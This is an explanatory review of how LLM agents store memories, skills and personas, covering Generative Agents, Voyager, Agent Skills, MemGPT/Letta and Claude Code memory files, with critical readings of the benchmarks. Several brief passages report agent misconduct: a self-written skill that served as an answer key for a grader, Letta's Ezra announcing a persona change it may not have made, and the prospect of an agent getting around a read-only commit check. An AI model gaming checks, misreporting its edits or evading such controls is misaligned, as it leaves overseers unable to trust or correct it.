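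The reduced versions were not run in Smallville. They answered interview questions using memories that the full design had gathered, with some kinds of record switched off. Park and colleagues did this because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare, and they think it understates the benefit of the missing parts. They may be right, but it also means that the experiment measured how characters describe their lives, not how they behave in the simulation. One of the five kinds of question was written to require reflection, and the published ratings don't separate the kinds, so the 3-point gain could come largely from those questions. The crowdworkers also set a low standard for comparison, since four of the 25 had to be replaced after giving incoherent or out-of-character answers to a check question.

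In the simulation, Isabella began with only the intention to hold a party. By the end, twelve other agents had heard about it and five of them came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The simulation was not also run without reflections, so it cannot show what they contributed to this behaviour.

### Embellished memories

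The characters seldom invented experiences. Six of their 453 answers about whether they knew another character were hallucinated. More often, they failed to retrieve a record or added details to one. Rajiv Patel, who had heard that Sam was running for mayor, said he had not been following the election closely. Tom Moreno remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but wasn't sure there was a party, because he had retrieved the record of his plan but not the one about the party.

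Isabella correctly recalled Sam's candidacy but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which no one had told her. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as the man who wrote *Wealth of Nations*. That fact came from the model's training and is about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

When asked what inspired him most, Klaus named his research and then the "intersection of local politics, medication development, and mathematical patterns in nature". The list is odd for a sociologist who studies gentrification, and it reads like a blend of several neighbours' interests. Park and colleagues do not discuss this published answer.

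GPT-3.5 Turbo made all these errors, and newer models should make fewer. But the retrieval failures come partly from the scoring formula, so a better model that uses the same formula will still be prone to them.

### Whether reflection does more than sound right

People who judge believability ask whether an answer suits the character, so a false reflection can pass if it is in character. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review by Larooij and colleagues in which 22 of 35 papers on social simulation with language models used believability as their main test. Such a test can show that a simulation can produce some behaviour, but it gives little reason to trust the simulation in a new situation, where its accuracy depends on whether its mechanism resembles the real one.

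Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, studied the individual steps in such a design. Eight software engineers each took over two or three characters in a town built from Smallville's materials. At every step, GPT-4o generated three candidate outputs, and the engineer picked the best one or wrote a replacement. GPT-4o also ranked the candidates. Its top-ranked candidate matched the engineer's choice for 47.1% of reflections and 51.4% of the questions that guide them, compared with about 33% for random guessing. For importance ratings, the match was only 29.3%.

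The engineers replaced 324 importance ratings with their own but none of the reflections. Gao and colleagues attribute the high agreement on reflections to their being fairly formulaic and depending less on what is feasible in the situation. It seems easy for a model to write a general statement that a person will accept, and much harder for it to judge which memories will matter. In Park and colleagues' design, both retrieval and the trigger for reflection depend on that judgement. Each step had only one annotator, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed.

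Better importance ratings alone did not help much. When Gao and colleagues used an improved estimator and changed nothing else, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained between 0.02 and 0.22 points on five measures that language models scored from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o lost slightly on four of the five. Small open models improved far more after training on the engineers' choices at all steps, but this doesn't isolate the effect of reflection either.

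*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) does test how agents behave without reflection, though it measures cooperation rather than believability. Its agents play a donation game, in which each can give something up to benefit another, and gossip about who behaved well. Without reflections, o4-mini and the reasoning mode of DeepSeek-V3.1 still cooperated almost all the time, while Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct stopped cooperating altogether. The paper concludes that models with weaker reasoning need the reflections. That fits only some of its results, since GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also kept cooperation above 90% without them. Gossip appears to account for most of the cooperation.

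Observers of such simulations tend to find both realistic behaviour and errors. In a rumour simulation from the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), characters lied to avoid conversations, confronted each other over a rumour and expressed regret for their actions. They also hallucinated, and the software sometimes leaked information to them that they should not have had. A character's remorse depends on its record of events, so if that record is wrong, the character may express remorse for something that did not happen.

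The direct evidence that reflection makes characters more believable is still mainly the 3-point gain of 2023. On tasks with right answers, the evidence is less favourable to generalising. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that lessons tend to omit the conditions under which they apply, so a rule from one kind of task misleads the agent in another. Park and colleagues' design also gives the model its older reflections while it writes new ones, which hurt GPT-5.4's performance on the grid puzzles. In its favour, the design keeps every observation. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed the raw records from agents that had stored both records and lessons, accuracy fell to what it had been without memory.

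Some later systems based on Generative Agents set stricter conditions for reflections. In *CityReal* (2026), a simulation of city life, each agent reflects once at the end of the simulated day, much as the personal agent OpenClaw consolidates its notes at night. The model proposes up to four reflections, and each must state a tendency, the context in which it applies, the evidence for it and its implications for future behaviour. A proposed reflection with little evidence does not get its own entry. A proposed reflection that agrees with an existing one is merged into it, with the context refined and the new evidence added. An agent can hold at most 100 reflections, and beyond that the model summarises old or redundant ones.

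Asking for the context directly addresses the problem of lessons losing their conditions. Merging, however, rewrites stored text, which Park and colleagues avoided, and a merged entry no longer shows what the agent believed the day before. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the importance threshold but lets reflection revise an identity profile, while storing the original profile unchanged alongside it.

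## Voyager and libraries of self-written skills

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that stores what it learns as programs instead of written critiques or reflections. Voyager plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools, and its only overall goal is to discover as many different things as possible. GPT-4 picks the tasks and writes JavaScript code that controls the character. The harness gives GPT-4 a text description of the character's inventory, surroundings, health and position, but no view of the screen.

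### From a proposed task to a stored program

Each cycle begins with a call to GPT-4, which reads the character's state and the lists of completed and failed tasks, then proposes one new task. The agent must be able to check from the character's status whether the task is done, so the prompt rules out building, placing, planting and trading.

GPT-3.5 then writes a general suggestion for how to do the task. The harness compares this suggestion and the latest messages from the game with the skill descriptions in the library, and retrieves the five skills that match most closely. The right skill was among the top five in 96.5% of 309 test searches. GPT-4 receives those five programs along with basic functions for mining, crafting and fighting, and writes a new program. The prompt includes an instruction to make the program general, because later programs will reuse it.

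After the program runs, a separate GPT-4 call acts as a critic. It compares the task with the character's final state, decides whether the program succeeded and, if not, suggests what to do. The code-writing call gets this critique together with any error messages and tries again, for up to four rounds. If all four fail, the agent adds the task to its list of failures and moves on to another.

The model writes every skill, but the harness saves only those the critic approves. GPT-3.5 describes each approved program in at most six sentences, and the harness stores the program under that description. The published algorithm has a step for adding skills but none for revising or deleting them. A person could delete a bad program by hand, but would also have to find every later program that calls it.

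### A pickaxe and eight blocks of stone

Examples in Voyager's prompts, which don't come from a single recorded run, show how one skill becomes part of another. The task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, but after the first attempt the character has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, and no pickaxe. The critic rejects the attempt, says the materials were sufficient, and advises using three planks and two sticks at the table. Once a later version of the code puts a pickaxe in the inventory, the harness can save the program as `craftWoodenPickaxe`.

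Mining stone requires a pickaxe, so the larger skill, `mineCobblestone`, first looks for one in the inventory and calls `craftWoodenPickaxe` if there is none. It then equips the pickaxe, explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks. The agent doesn't have to work out again how to make a pickaxe, but any fault in `craftWoodenPickaxe` also affects `mineCobblestone`.

### The library's contribution in 2023

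Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with Reflexion and two other agents: ReAct, which reasons in text between actions, and AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals. They ran each agent three times, for 160 prompting rounds per run. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best of the others. It made its first iron tool after 21 rounds on average, compared with 135 for AutoGPT. ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden tool. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs.

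Wang and colleagues had to adapt the other agents, which were designed for text tasks, to the game. They told these agents to explore and collect as many items as possible, without Voyager's step-by-step task proposals. Replacing those proposals with randomly chosen tasks cut the number of items Voyager found by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%. Without the library, Voyager kept pace with the full design at first and then levelled off. It reached stone tools slightly sooner than the full design did, but took eight more rounds to reach iron tools.

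For the transfer test, Wang and colleagues emptied the character's inventory, put it in a new world and set four tasks the agent had not seen before. The table shows the average number of rounds successful runs needed, with the number of successes out of three in brackets. The limit was 50 rounds.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |
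| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | – (0) | 30 (2) |
| AutoGPT | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) | – (0) |

The library cut the number of rounds Voyager needed by a fifth to a half. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 runs without it, so the library mainly made the agent faster at tasks it could already work out. AutoGPT gained more from the library, going from no successes to four. With three runs per task and a model from early 2023, these figures are better evidence that the library helps than of how much it helps.

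### A list of abilities, with gaps

The skill library is the closest thing Voyager has to a self-description, since the agent has no persona text and the names and descriptions of its programs list what it can do. `mineCobblestone` enters the library only after the critic has found the stone in the inventory, whereas a model can write "I am a skilled miner" into a persona without any such check. Each entry also includes the code that does what it describes. AutoGPT's gains from using the library show that such a description can be true of any agent able to run the programs.

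Voyager keeps a list of failed tasks separate from the skill library, which omits what the agent cannot do. The prompt labels these tasks as too hard, and Voyager reads the list whenever it chooses its next task. Unlike most self-descriptions, the list includes limits that the agent found by trying.

The critic can reject a program that worked or accept one that failed. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof that the character had beaten a spider, which could keep a working program out of the library. A failed program could be accepted because one of the example answers given to the critic treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the character killed a zombie, even though the character might already have been carrying some.

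A correct verdict shows only that a skill worked under the conditions of the test. One published skill, `craftWoodenPlanks`, checks the inventory for a log and mines one if there is none. It doesn't check again after mining, so it tries to make planks with a log it still records as missing. The program presumably passed because the character already had logs during the test. Another skill assumes that the character has an iron pickaxe, although the prompt tells GPT-4 to check for required items.

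Skills also go out of date. If the bookshop owner moved the website to another host, the agent's publishing skill would stay in the library with the same description until a run failed. Voyager doesn't retest stored skills, and it never tests their descriptions, which GPT-3.5 writes from the code rather than from what happened in the game.

### Skill folders

Most current agents keep skills in folders. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced this format in October 2025, and Anthropic made it an open standard that December. Each folder contains a SKILL.md file that starts with a name and a short description. When a session starts, the harness puts the names and descriptions of all installed skills in the system prompt. If the model judges a skill relevant, it reads the full instructions in SKILL.md, which may point to further files or scripts.

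For example, Anthropic's skill for PDF documents keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which Claude opens only when it has a form to fill in. A script in the same folder lists a document's form fields, and Claude can run it without reading the script or the document into its context window.

In Voyager the harness searches for relevant skills, while here the model chooses from a list included in every call. The list is more of a self-description than Voyager's library was, because the model always sees a statement of what the agent can supposedly do. But the format doesn't require a skill to be tested before it is added to the list, and many skills contain nothing that a harness could run. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills and downloaded 767,430, of which 59.9% consisted of only the SKILL.md file.

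Anthropic's guide is mainly for people who write skills, though it suggests asking Claude to record its successful approaches and common mistakes in one. Anthropic also hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Later systems already let agents do much of this:

- In Letta's agents, a built-in skill helps the agent write new ones. Letta's *Skills* explains that an agent can keep skills in its own memory, so that they stay with it "as part of its identity" when it moves to another machine. That memory is a version-controlled folder, so a user can recover earlier wording. If a project has a skill with the same name, the project's version takes precedence.
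- Hermes Agent, a personal agent from the company Nous Research, has wider edit rights. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent can change or delete any skill in its main folder, and users can switch on an approval step for such changes. It can also edit skills in shared folders unless file permissions prevent it. Skills that come with a code project load only after the user has marked the project as trusted.

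An agent that saves a skill after every new problem soon has dozens of near-duplicates. Hermes therefore runs a maintenance routine, described in Nous Research's *Curator*. By default it handles only skills the agent wrote. It marks a skill as stale after 30 days without use and after 90 moves it to an archive folder, where a user can still retrieve it. A model then reviews the skills, merges overlapping ones and patches those that are out of date. Because the time limits depend only on use, the routine would archive a sound skill for filing annual accounts before the agent needed it again, and would keep a faulty skill in daily use unless the model's review found the fault.

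### Human-written and self-written skills

Li and colleagues tested whether skills help on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, with scripts that checked the results. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills that people had written or selected raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of the combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills:

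| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, which used seven combinations and a slightly different set of tasks, so the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

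In the later version, one session read the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills. Li and colleagues examined a small number of the logs and found several separate problems:

- In 10 of 12 logs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened or mentioned the skills.
- In one Claude Code run, the skill-writing session had already produced a correct file, but it was still writing the skill when the run ended, and no solution was submitted.
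- One skill insisted that a 3D scan used millimetres and included a script that converted the units. Two sessions ran it without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task itself was partly to blame.
- In the clearest success, the skill listed the exact page elements that the checker would inspect. It worked as an answer key for that one task.

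Unused skills can explain why the agents gained nothing, but not why they fell below the baseline. Missing runs could account for at most about three points of the drop. Some of the drop with Codex and Gemini CLI remains unexplained.

The measured gain from human-curated skills is probably an overestimate, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, curated skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by steering the agent away from a simpler method that would have worked. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance on these tasks dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, or pick the curated ones out from among distractors.

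Letta had reported a much better result for self-written skills in December 2025. In *Skill Learning*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. A model then reviewed each attempt, and the agent turned the review into a skill. With these skills, the success rate rose by 9 points from a baseline of about 43%. When the review also included error output from the tests that graded the task, the gain was 15.7 points. On one task that required updating old code, the agent had fixed errors as they appeared and missed some. With a skill, it searched for every outdated pattern before building, and succeeded.

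Both experiments used the same Anthropic skill for writing skills, so their results more likely differ because the agents had different information. Letta's agent wrote its skill after a full attempt at the task, and in the better condition it also had information about which tests had failed. The agents in SkillsBench had to guess the difficulties of a task they were not allowed to solve. Letta also tested its skills on the same tasks they came from, so a skill could include facts about that task, much like a self-critique in Reflexion. Li and colleagues treated a similar advantage as leakage.

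Neither experiment therefore shows whether a library helps with tasks its author did not foresee. *SkillGenBench* (2026) makes this criticism of SkillsBench, where the agent writes each skill after seeing the task and uses it immediately. The paper proposes a test in which agents must write their skills before they see the tasks. Voyager's new-world test came closer to this, because the agent had written its skills during earlier play.

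Self-written skills can beat human-curated ones on SkillsBench if software optimises them. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a success rate of 60.7% with its optimised skills, 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with self-written skills that lacked this optimisation. But the optimised skills are specific to their tasks, so they may not help with other tasks.

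## MemGPT, Letta and the editable persona block

Voyager's skill library describes only what the agent can do. *MemGPT* (Packer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gave an agent a persona, a description of who it is, along with functions for rewriting it during a conversation. The company Letta grew out of this work and has since changed who makes the edits and how the software stores them. The persona is now an ordinary text file with a history of changes.

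### Main memory and disk

A computer program can work only with data in main memory, which is fast but small. The disk is much larger, and the operating system moves data between the two so that the program seems to have more main memory than the machine does. In MemGPT, Packer and colleagues treat the model's context window as main memory and external databases as the disk. An operating system moves data automatically, but in MemGPT the model itself selects what to save and fetch, by calling functions.

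| Part | Contents | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions (in the context window) | How the memory works and which functions exist | Nobody during the agent's lifetime |
| Working context (in the context window) | The persona and key facts about the user | The model, through function calls |
| Message queue (in the context window) | Recent messages, warnings and function results, plus a summary of older ones | The harness |
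| Recall storage (outside) | Every past message | The harness; the model can search it |
| Archival storage (outside) | Texts of any length | The model, which can also search it |

In 2023, GPT-4's standard context window could hold about 140 short messages. MemGPT's harness therefore warns the model when space runs low, so that it can save anything important. A later version of the paper, by Packer, Wooders and colleagues, gives the example of a warning when the window is 70% full. When the window is full, the harness removes a batch of older messages and merges them into the summary. The full messages stay in recall storage.

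When the harness issues a warning, the agent can turn a passing remark into a lasting description. In one published example, a user said he liked Formula 1 and sailing for the speed and the adrenaline. After the warning, the agent saved a taste for high-speed activities as a "Key Personality Trait".

Another example shows a weakness of keeping the persona and the facts about the user in one text. The agent asked a user about horror films, and he replied that he preferred romantic comedies. The agent then replaced the stored sentence "I watch horror movies." with "I like romantic comedies." Nothing in the wording of either sentence shows that it describes the user, so an agent could later mistake the new one for a description of itself. Letta now keeps the two kinds of text under separate labels, "persona" and "human".

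### One edit, step by step

Letta's tool for small changes, `core_memory_replace`, takes a label, the old text and the new text. In *programming agent memory*, a DeepLearning.AI lesson, the tool changes a user's name from Sarah to Bob. It can also change the agent's persona. For example, the bookshop owner, who remembers the broken checkout page, might object to the line "I am a careful engineer who never publishes untested work" in the agent's persona.

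1. The owner tells the agent to stop calling itself careful and to report what it has tested. The harness adds her message to the queue and calls the model.
2. The model responds with a call to `core_memory_replace`. It supplies the label "persona", the old line, and a new line: "Before I publish, I tell the owner which tests I ran."
3. The harness checks the call. If the persona is read-only or the new text exceeds the size limit, the harness returns an error and changes nothing. Otherwise it saves the new line in its database.
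4. The harness rebuilds the system prompt from the database. From the next call on, the model reads the new line where the old one used to be.

For a while, the model can still see the owner's complaint and its own function call in the message queue. Once the harness removes them, the agent can find the exchange only by searching recall storage.

The new line is better because the owner can check whether the agent follows it. But the harness would also have saved "I am the finest engineer in the trade". *Letta*, a May 2026 review of Letta's code, points out that the software can reject a malformed edit but has no way to evaluate whether an edit is worth keeping.

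In a more innocent example from Letta, an agent that has said it prefers vanilla ice cream saves this to its persona so that it will give the same answer next time. The first answer may have been little more than chance, but once saved, it becomes the reason for the later ones.

### The conversation tests

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on conversations from Multi-Session Chat, a dataset in which pairs of people play fixed characters over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. A language model wrote a question that no one could answer without the old messages. The baseline model received summaries of the five sessions, while MemGPT could search the full text. Another model judged the answers.

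| Version of the paper | Model | Correct with summaries | Correct with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4 | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Later version | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| Later version | GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| Later version | GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

The gains reported in the later version are probably too large. The baseline models were instructed to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information, while MemGPT was instructed to make its best guess, and the judge was instructed to be generous. The "NO ANSWER" instruction might also explain why GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo without MemGPT, if GPT-4 gave that reply more readily.

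The baseline was also weak because it relied on summaries, even though all five sessions of a dozen messages, about 60 in total, should have fitted into GPT-4's context window. In the October 2023 version, GPT-4's score rose to 79.2%, only 3.2 points below MemGPT, when it saw the full text of just the latest session and summaries of the other four. So the test mostly measured the information lost in summaries. It also didn't require an agent to edit its own memory, since the harness fills recall storage automatically.

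A second test, more relevant to the persona, required the agent to open a new conversation with a message that drew on what it knew about the user. Packer and colleagues scored each message by its similarity to a list of facts about that person. Messages by human writers scored 0.823. MemGPT scored 0.817 with all its memory and 0.820 without recall storage, but only 0.749 without the working context. The agent generally didn't search its old conversations before greeting someone, so it used only the facts already in its context window.

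With its working context, one agent mentioned the user's coffee and law-school entrance exam and its own job as a museum tour guide, while without it the agent invited the user to "dive into the world of shared ideas". But the score favours messages that pack in facts, and MemGPT's were wordier than the human ones. Neither test measured whether an agent behaves differently after rewriting its persona.

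Only some models of the time could manage their own memory. GPT-4 rarely made faulty function calls, but GPT-3.5 made them consistently, and popular versions of the open model Llama 2 70B sometimes called functions that did not exist. Tool use has since become routine for language models.

### Letta's memory blocks

In Letta, the working context became a set of memory blocks. Each block has a label, text, a size limit and a description of its purpose. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, the model relies mainly on this description when it reads or edits the block. If a developer creates a persona block without a description, Letta describes it by default as storing details of the agent's current persona and guiding how the agent behaves.

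Developers can create other blocks. Letta suggests trying one labelled `emotional_state` and watching the agent begin to use it. The agent may fill in such a block only because of its label, so the entries are poor evidence that it has emotions.

Developers can make a block read-only, and the *Letta* code review confirms that the software enforces this. Letta's programming reference page *Update Block For Agent* lists the setting as deprecated, but the file system that replaced blocks has its own read-only mark.

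Developers can also change blocks through the programming interface. Each such update replaces the block's entire text. If a developer's script and the agent change the same block at about the same time, the later write erases the earlier one. Suppose a script reads the bookshop agent's persona, the agent then adds a line about testing, and the script writes back its older copy with a new greeting. The line about testing is lost, and the agent is not notified. Letta recommends making a block read-only if agents should not modify it, and overwriting blocks only where losing earlier changes is acceptable.

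Several agents can share one block, so one edit changes it for all of them. This suits company policies, which Letta suggests making read-only. But if a shared block is writable, one agent can change the text that another agent reads about its own role. Deleting the block removes it from every agent that uses it.

The prompt shows the model a block's description, length, limit and text, but not who wrote the text, so the model can't tell from the block whether a sentence in its persona came from an earlier call, another agent or the developer.

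The agent's memory tools cannot change read-only blocks, the stored record of past messages or the system instructions that explain how memory works. A developer can edit those instructions, and *building agents with memory*, a lesson from the same course, recommends doing so to refine an agent's behaviour.

### An agent's account of its own persona

Ezra, an agent that answers questions on Letta's forum, wrote in the thread *How does memory work in Letta?* that more than a dozen memory blocks are always in its context. One of them, `persona_core`, holds its identity and purpose in read-only text set by a person named Cameron. Ezra edits other blocks itself. For example, after Cameron told it that Letta was not a retrieval framework, it added the point to a block about the team's philosophy.

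Ezra also wrote that its persona block "has evolved through corrections". Ezra was too formal at first and then explained too much, so Cameron adjusted the guidance on tone. By Ezra's account, a person made these changes to its manner, while the agent mainly kept notes on facts and recurring problems.

A user then complained that Ezra kept writing sentences of the form "not just X, it's Y". Ezra agreed and replied that it was updating its persona block to avoid them. The thread does not show the edit, and the reply is hard to reconcile with a read-only persona. Ezra may have had a second persona block that it could edit, or it may have announced a change that it never made. We would have to inspect the blocks to find out.

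In its next reply, Ezra wrote that it aimed to sound like a person, "not like Claude wearing a support agent costume", which is close to the habit it had just promised to drop. Even if Ezra did save the new rule, one line in a persona may not override habits from the model's training.

### Sleep-time compute

An agent that edits its memory during a conversation keeps the user waiting and can neglect the task in hand. Its notes also become untidy, because it adds them piece by piece. Letta's answer in April 2025 was to move the work into the background. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, write the idea as two steps:

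$$S(c) \to c'$$

$$T_b(q, c') \to a$$

Here $c$ is text available in advance, such as a code base or a past conversation. While the user is away, the model draws inferences from $c$ and produces a new version, $c'$. When a question $q$ arrives, the model gives its answer $a$ from $c'$, with a much smaller budget $b$ than it would need to answer from $c$.

Lin and colleagues tested this by splitting maths problems into a background part and a question. With the preparation, models needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. When ten questions shared a background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5, assuming that computation costs ten times as much while a user is waiting. The preparation helped most with questions that were easy to predict from the background. When models could use a lot of computation after the question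 arrived, they did slightly better on the easier set of problems without the preparation, perhaps because the notes distracted them. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the easier problems, and reasoning models such as o1 on the harder ones. They did not test whether the preparation changes how an agent describes itself.

In the experiment, the background model's prompt described the persona and the facts about the user as read-only, and directed the model to write to a separate block. Its instructions for uncertain cases were to consider the possible conclusions and then state the most likely new facts. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a maths question, but in notes about a person it would present guesses as facts, much as in Generative Agents Klaus's reading became a claim that he enjoyed reading.

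Letta's product gave the background agent, called the sleep-time agent, wider permissions. Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) explains that the software creates this agent alongside a primary agent. The primary agent talks to the user, runs tools and searches old conversations, but it has no tools for editing its memory blocks. The sleep-time agent has those tools and uses them on both its own blocks and the primary agent's. The *Letta* code review found the same division in the code. The sleep-time agent therefore writes the primary agent's persona, and the two may run on different models. Letta's example pairs a small, fast model for conversation with a larger one for memory.

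Letta's *Sleep-time agents*, which labels the feature experimental, says the background agent runs after every five steps of the primary agent by default. If the bookshop owner asks the primary agent to describe itself differently, it can agree but can't make the change. The old persona stays in the prompt until the background agent next runs, and the new wording depends on how the background agent interprets the conversation.

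The background agent has its own persona, which affects how it edits. The forum thread *Optimizing `memory_persona` block* gives the default text, in which the agent calls itself an expert in conversation memory that consolidates notes, finds patterns in the user's behaviour and makes inferences. One user's personal agent had written a replacement for this text. Finding out why a persona changed may therefore also require reading the background agent's persona.

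Letta expected most of its agents to eventually work this way. But in 2026 it removed the old sleep-time and memory-block code from its coding agent, Letta Code, according to Letta's *Changelog*. By then Letta was moving its agents' memory into files.

### MemFS and the persona file

Letta announced the new design in February 2026 as Context Repositories, and now usually calls it MemFS, short for memory filesystem. It stores an agent's memory as a folder of text files tracked with Git, a program that software developers use to record changes to their code. Each recorded change, called a commit, saves the state of the files along with a short message about what changed. Letta says all its agents now use MemFS.

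The persona is in `persona.md`, which the harness loads into the system prompt on every turn along with a few other files, such as one about the user. As late as July 2026, Letta kept these files in a `system` subfolder of the memory folder. In newer agents they are at the top level. Reference notes and skills stay outside the prompt until the agent opens them.

The agent edits these files with the same tools it uses for other files, and it can write scripts to change many at once. This let the main agent edit its persona again, which the sleep-time design had prevented. The agent can also move files in and out of the part that the harness always loads, and so decide when it will read them again. In the version with the `system` folder, an agent could delete `persona.md` and commit the deletion, which would remove the persona from its prompt.

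Marking a file read-only prevents this. Letta's *Git-Backed Memory Repos*, a skill file written for agents, describes a script that runs before each commit and rejects any change to a read-only file. Only the user or Letta's server can add or remove the mark. The server also rejects changes that break the rules, which is useful because an agent with command-line access might find a way around a script on its own machine. An agent that stores its memory only on the user's computer does not have that server check.

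Letta has largely removed the size limit. Memory blocks in its examples had room for 5,000 characters, but by June 2026 Letta described the limit on a memory file as an optional leftover from the older system. A persona file can now grow until it takes up too much of the prompt. Users can run a command that checks how much of the prompt the memory takes up and looks for duplicates.

Background workers still revise the memory, in a process Letta calls dreaming. Letta's *Memory* stresses that they are separate from the earlier sleep-time agents. A worker starts after a set number of steps or when the harness compacts the conversation. It reads recent conversations and edits its own working copy of the folder, so the main agent can keep working. Git then merges the changes. If the worker and the main agent have changed the same passage, Git reports a conflict that someone or something has to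 resolve. With memory blocks, the later write would have erased the earlier one.

Users can have the agent review a worker's proposed changes before they take effect. According to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, the agent reviews them in a second background conversation and does not ask the user for approval. The user can inspect the changes afterwards or edit `persona.md` directly in the web app.

Letta's *Shared memory* explains that agents can now work on common files in a separate shared folder, which belongs to the organisation. Each agent's persona stays in that agent's own folder, so an agent that edits the team's notes no longer risks rewriting another agent's identity, provided that nobody puts identity text in the shared folder.

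### What version history can undo

Suppose a background worker adds the line "I publish small fixes without waiting for the tests" to the bookshop agent's persona on 1 March, and the owner notices at the end of the month. The history shows her the date of the change, the earlier wording and the message the worker wrote. She can remove that one line and keep everything else the agent learned in March.

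Her other option is to restore a backup of the whole memory folder, but this overwrites the current version. She would lose a month of useful notes along with the bad line, unless she recovered them from the history. Restoring a single line can also be awkward if the agent has since reorganised its memory. Letta's clean-up routine splits large files and merges duplicates, so the line may be in a different file, with different wording.

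Besides any lost orders, some effects of the line would remain after it was removed. The agent may have written a publishing skill that skips the tests, and that skill would stay in the folder until someone found it. Letta also keeps conversations separately from the memory files, so an agent with a corrected persona can still search them and find a month of examples of publishing without testing.

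The Git history also can't show whether an edit was faithful to the conversation, only that it happened. The *Letta* code review notes that an entry need not point to the messages it came from. In Generative Agents, each reflection at least carried pointers to its supposed evidence. In MemFS, the owner has the commit message, but an agent that misread the conversation may have written that too. If she can find the original conversation, she can compare the new line with it herself.

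Letta sets up each folder so that the agent's commits carry the agent's name, which helps the user tell its edits from her own. This doesn't work for edits the agent never committed, since Git has no record of them. If the agent runs only on the user's computer, she is responsible for backing up the history.

Git keeps earlier versions of the agent's memory, which is a drawback when information needs to be erased. If the agent saves a customer's private details and later deletes them, the harness stops loading them into the prompt, but they remain in earlier commits and in every copy of the folder that includes its history.

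## Project memory files in coding agents

The files that coding agents read usually belong to a code project, and several people and agents may share them, whereas a persona file in Letta belongs to one agent. At the start of each session, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads text from instruction files called CLAUDE.md, which people write, and from a store called auto memory, which Claude writes. Anthropic added auto memory in February 2026, according to an article by Sawers (2026) for the software company Tessl.

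### Four levels of CLAUDE.md

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four levels, which Claude Code loads in this order:

| Level | Typical contents | Who gets the text |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Company coding standards, security policies | Everyone who uses the machine |
| User | Personal preferences and shortcuts | One user, in all projects |
| Project | Test commands, conventions, architecture | Everyone on the project, through version control |
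| Local | Private test data, addresses of test sites | One user, in one project |

The harness joins the files into one text. It also collects CLAUDE.md files from every folder above the one where the user started it, and puts the one from the nearest folder last. A CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder loads only when Claude opens or edits a file there.

A later file does not replace an earlier one, so the model may see two contradictory instructions. For rules kept in separate files, Anthropic's documentation in September 2026 still described project rules as having higher priority than a user's own. By November, Anthropic had changed the documentation to say that neither overrides the other and that Claude may follow either.

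The harness sends all this text as a user message after the system prompt. Claude Code skips any file over 4 MiB. Anthropic recommends keeping files under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. Files in subfolders have a tighter limit. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, Claude receives only the first 40,000 characters of such a file, plus an instruction to read the rest.

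When Claude Code compacts a long conversation, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. In Du's example, a ban on touching the production database disappeared after repeated summarising. The ban would have survived if someone had put it in that file. The project file is normally under version control, so a team can see who changed a line and restore the old wording.

### How a correction becomes a note

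Auto memory is on by default when Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. Claude saves four kinds of notes: facts about the user, feedback on its own work, facts about the project that the code doesn't show, and pointers to outside information such as a bug tracker. For example, if the bookshop owner tells Claude Code after the checkout failure to run all the tests even when a change looks small, Claude could save that as feedback.

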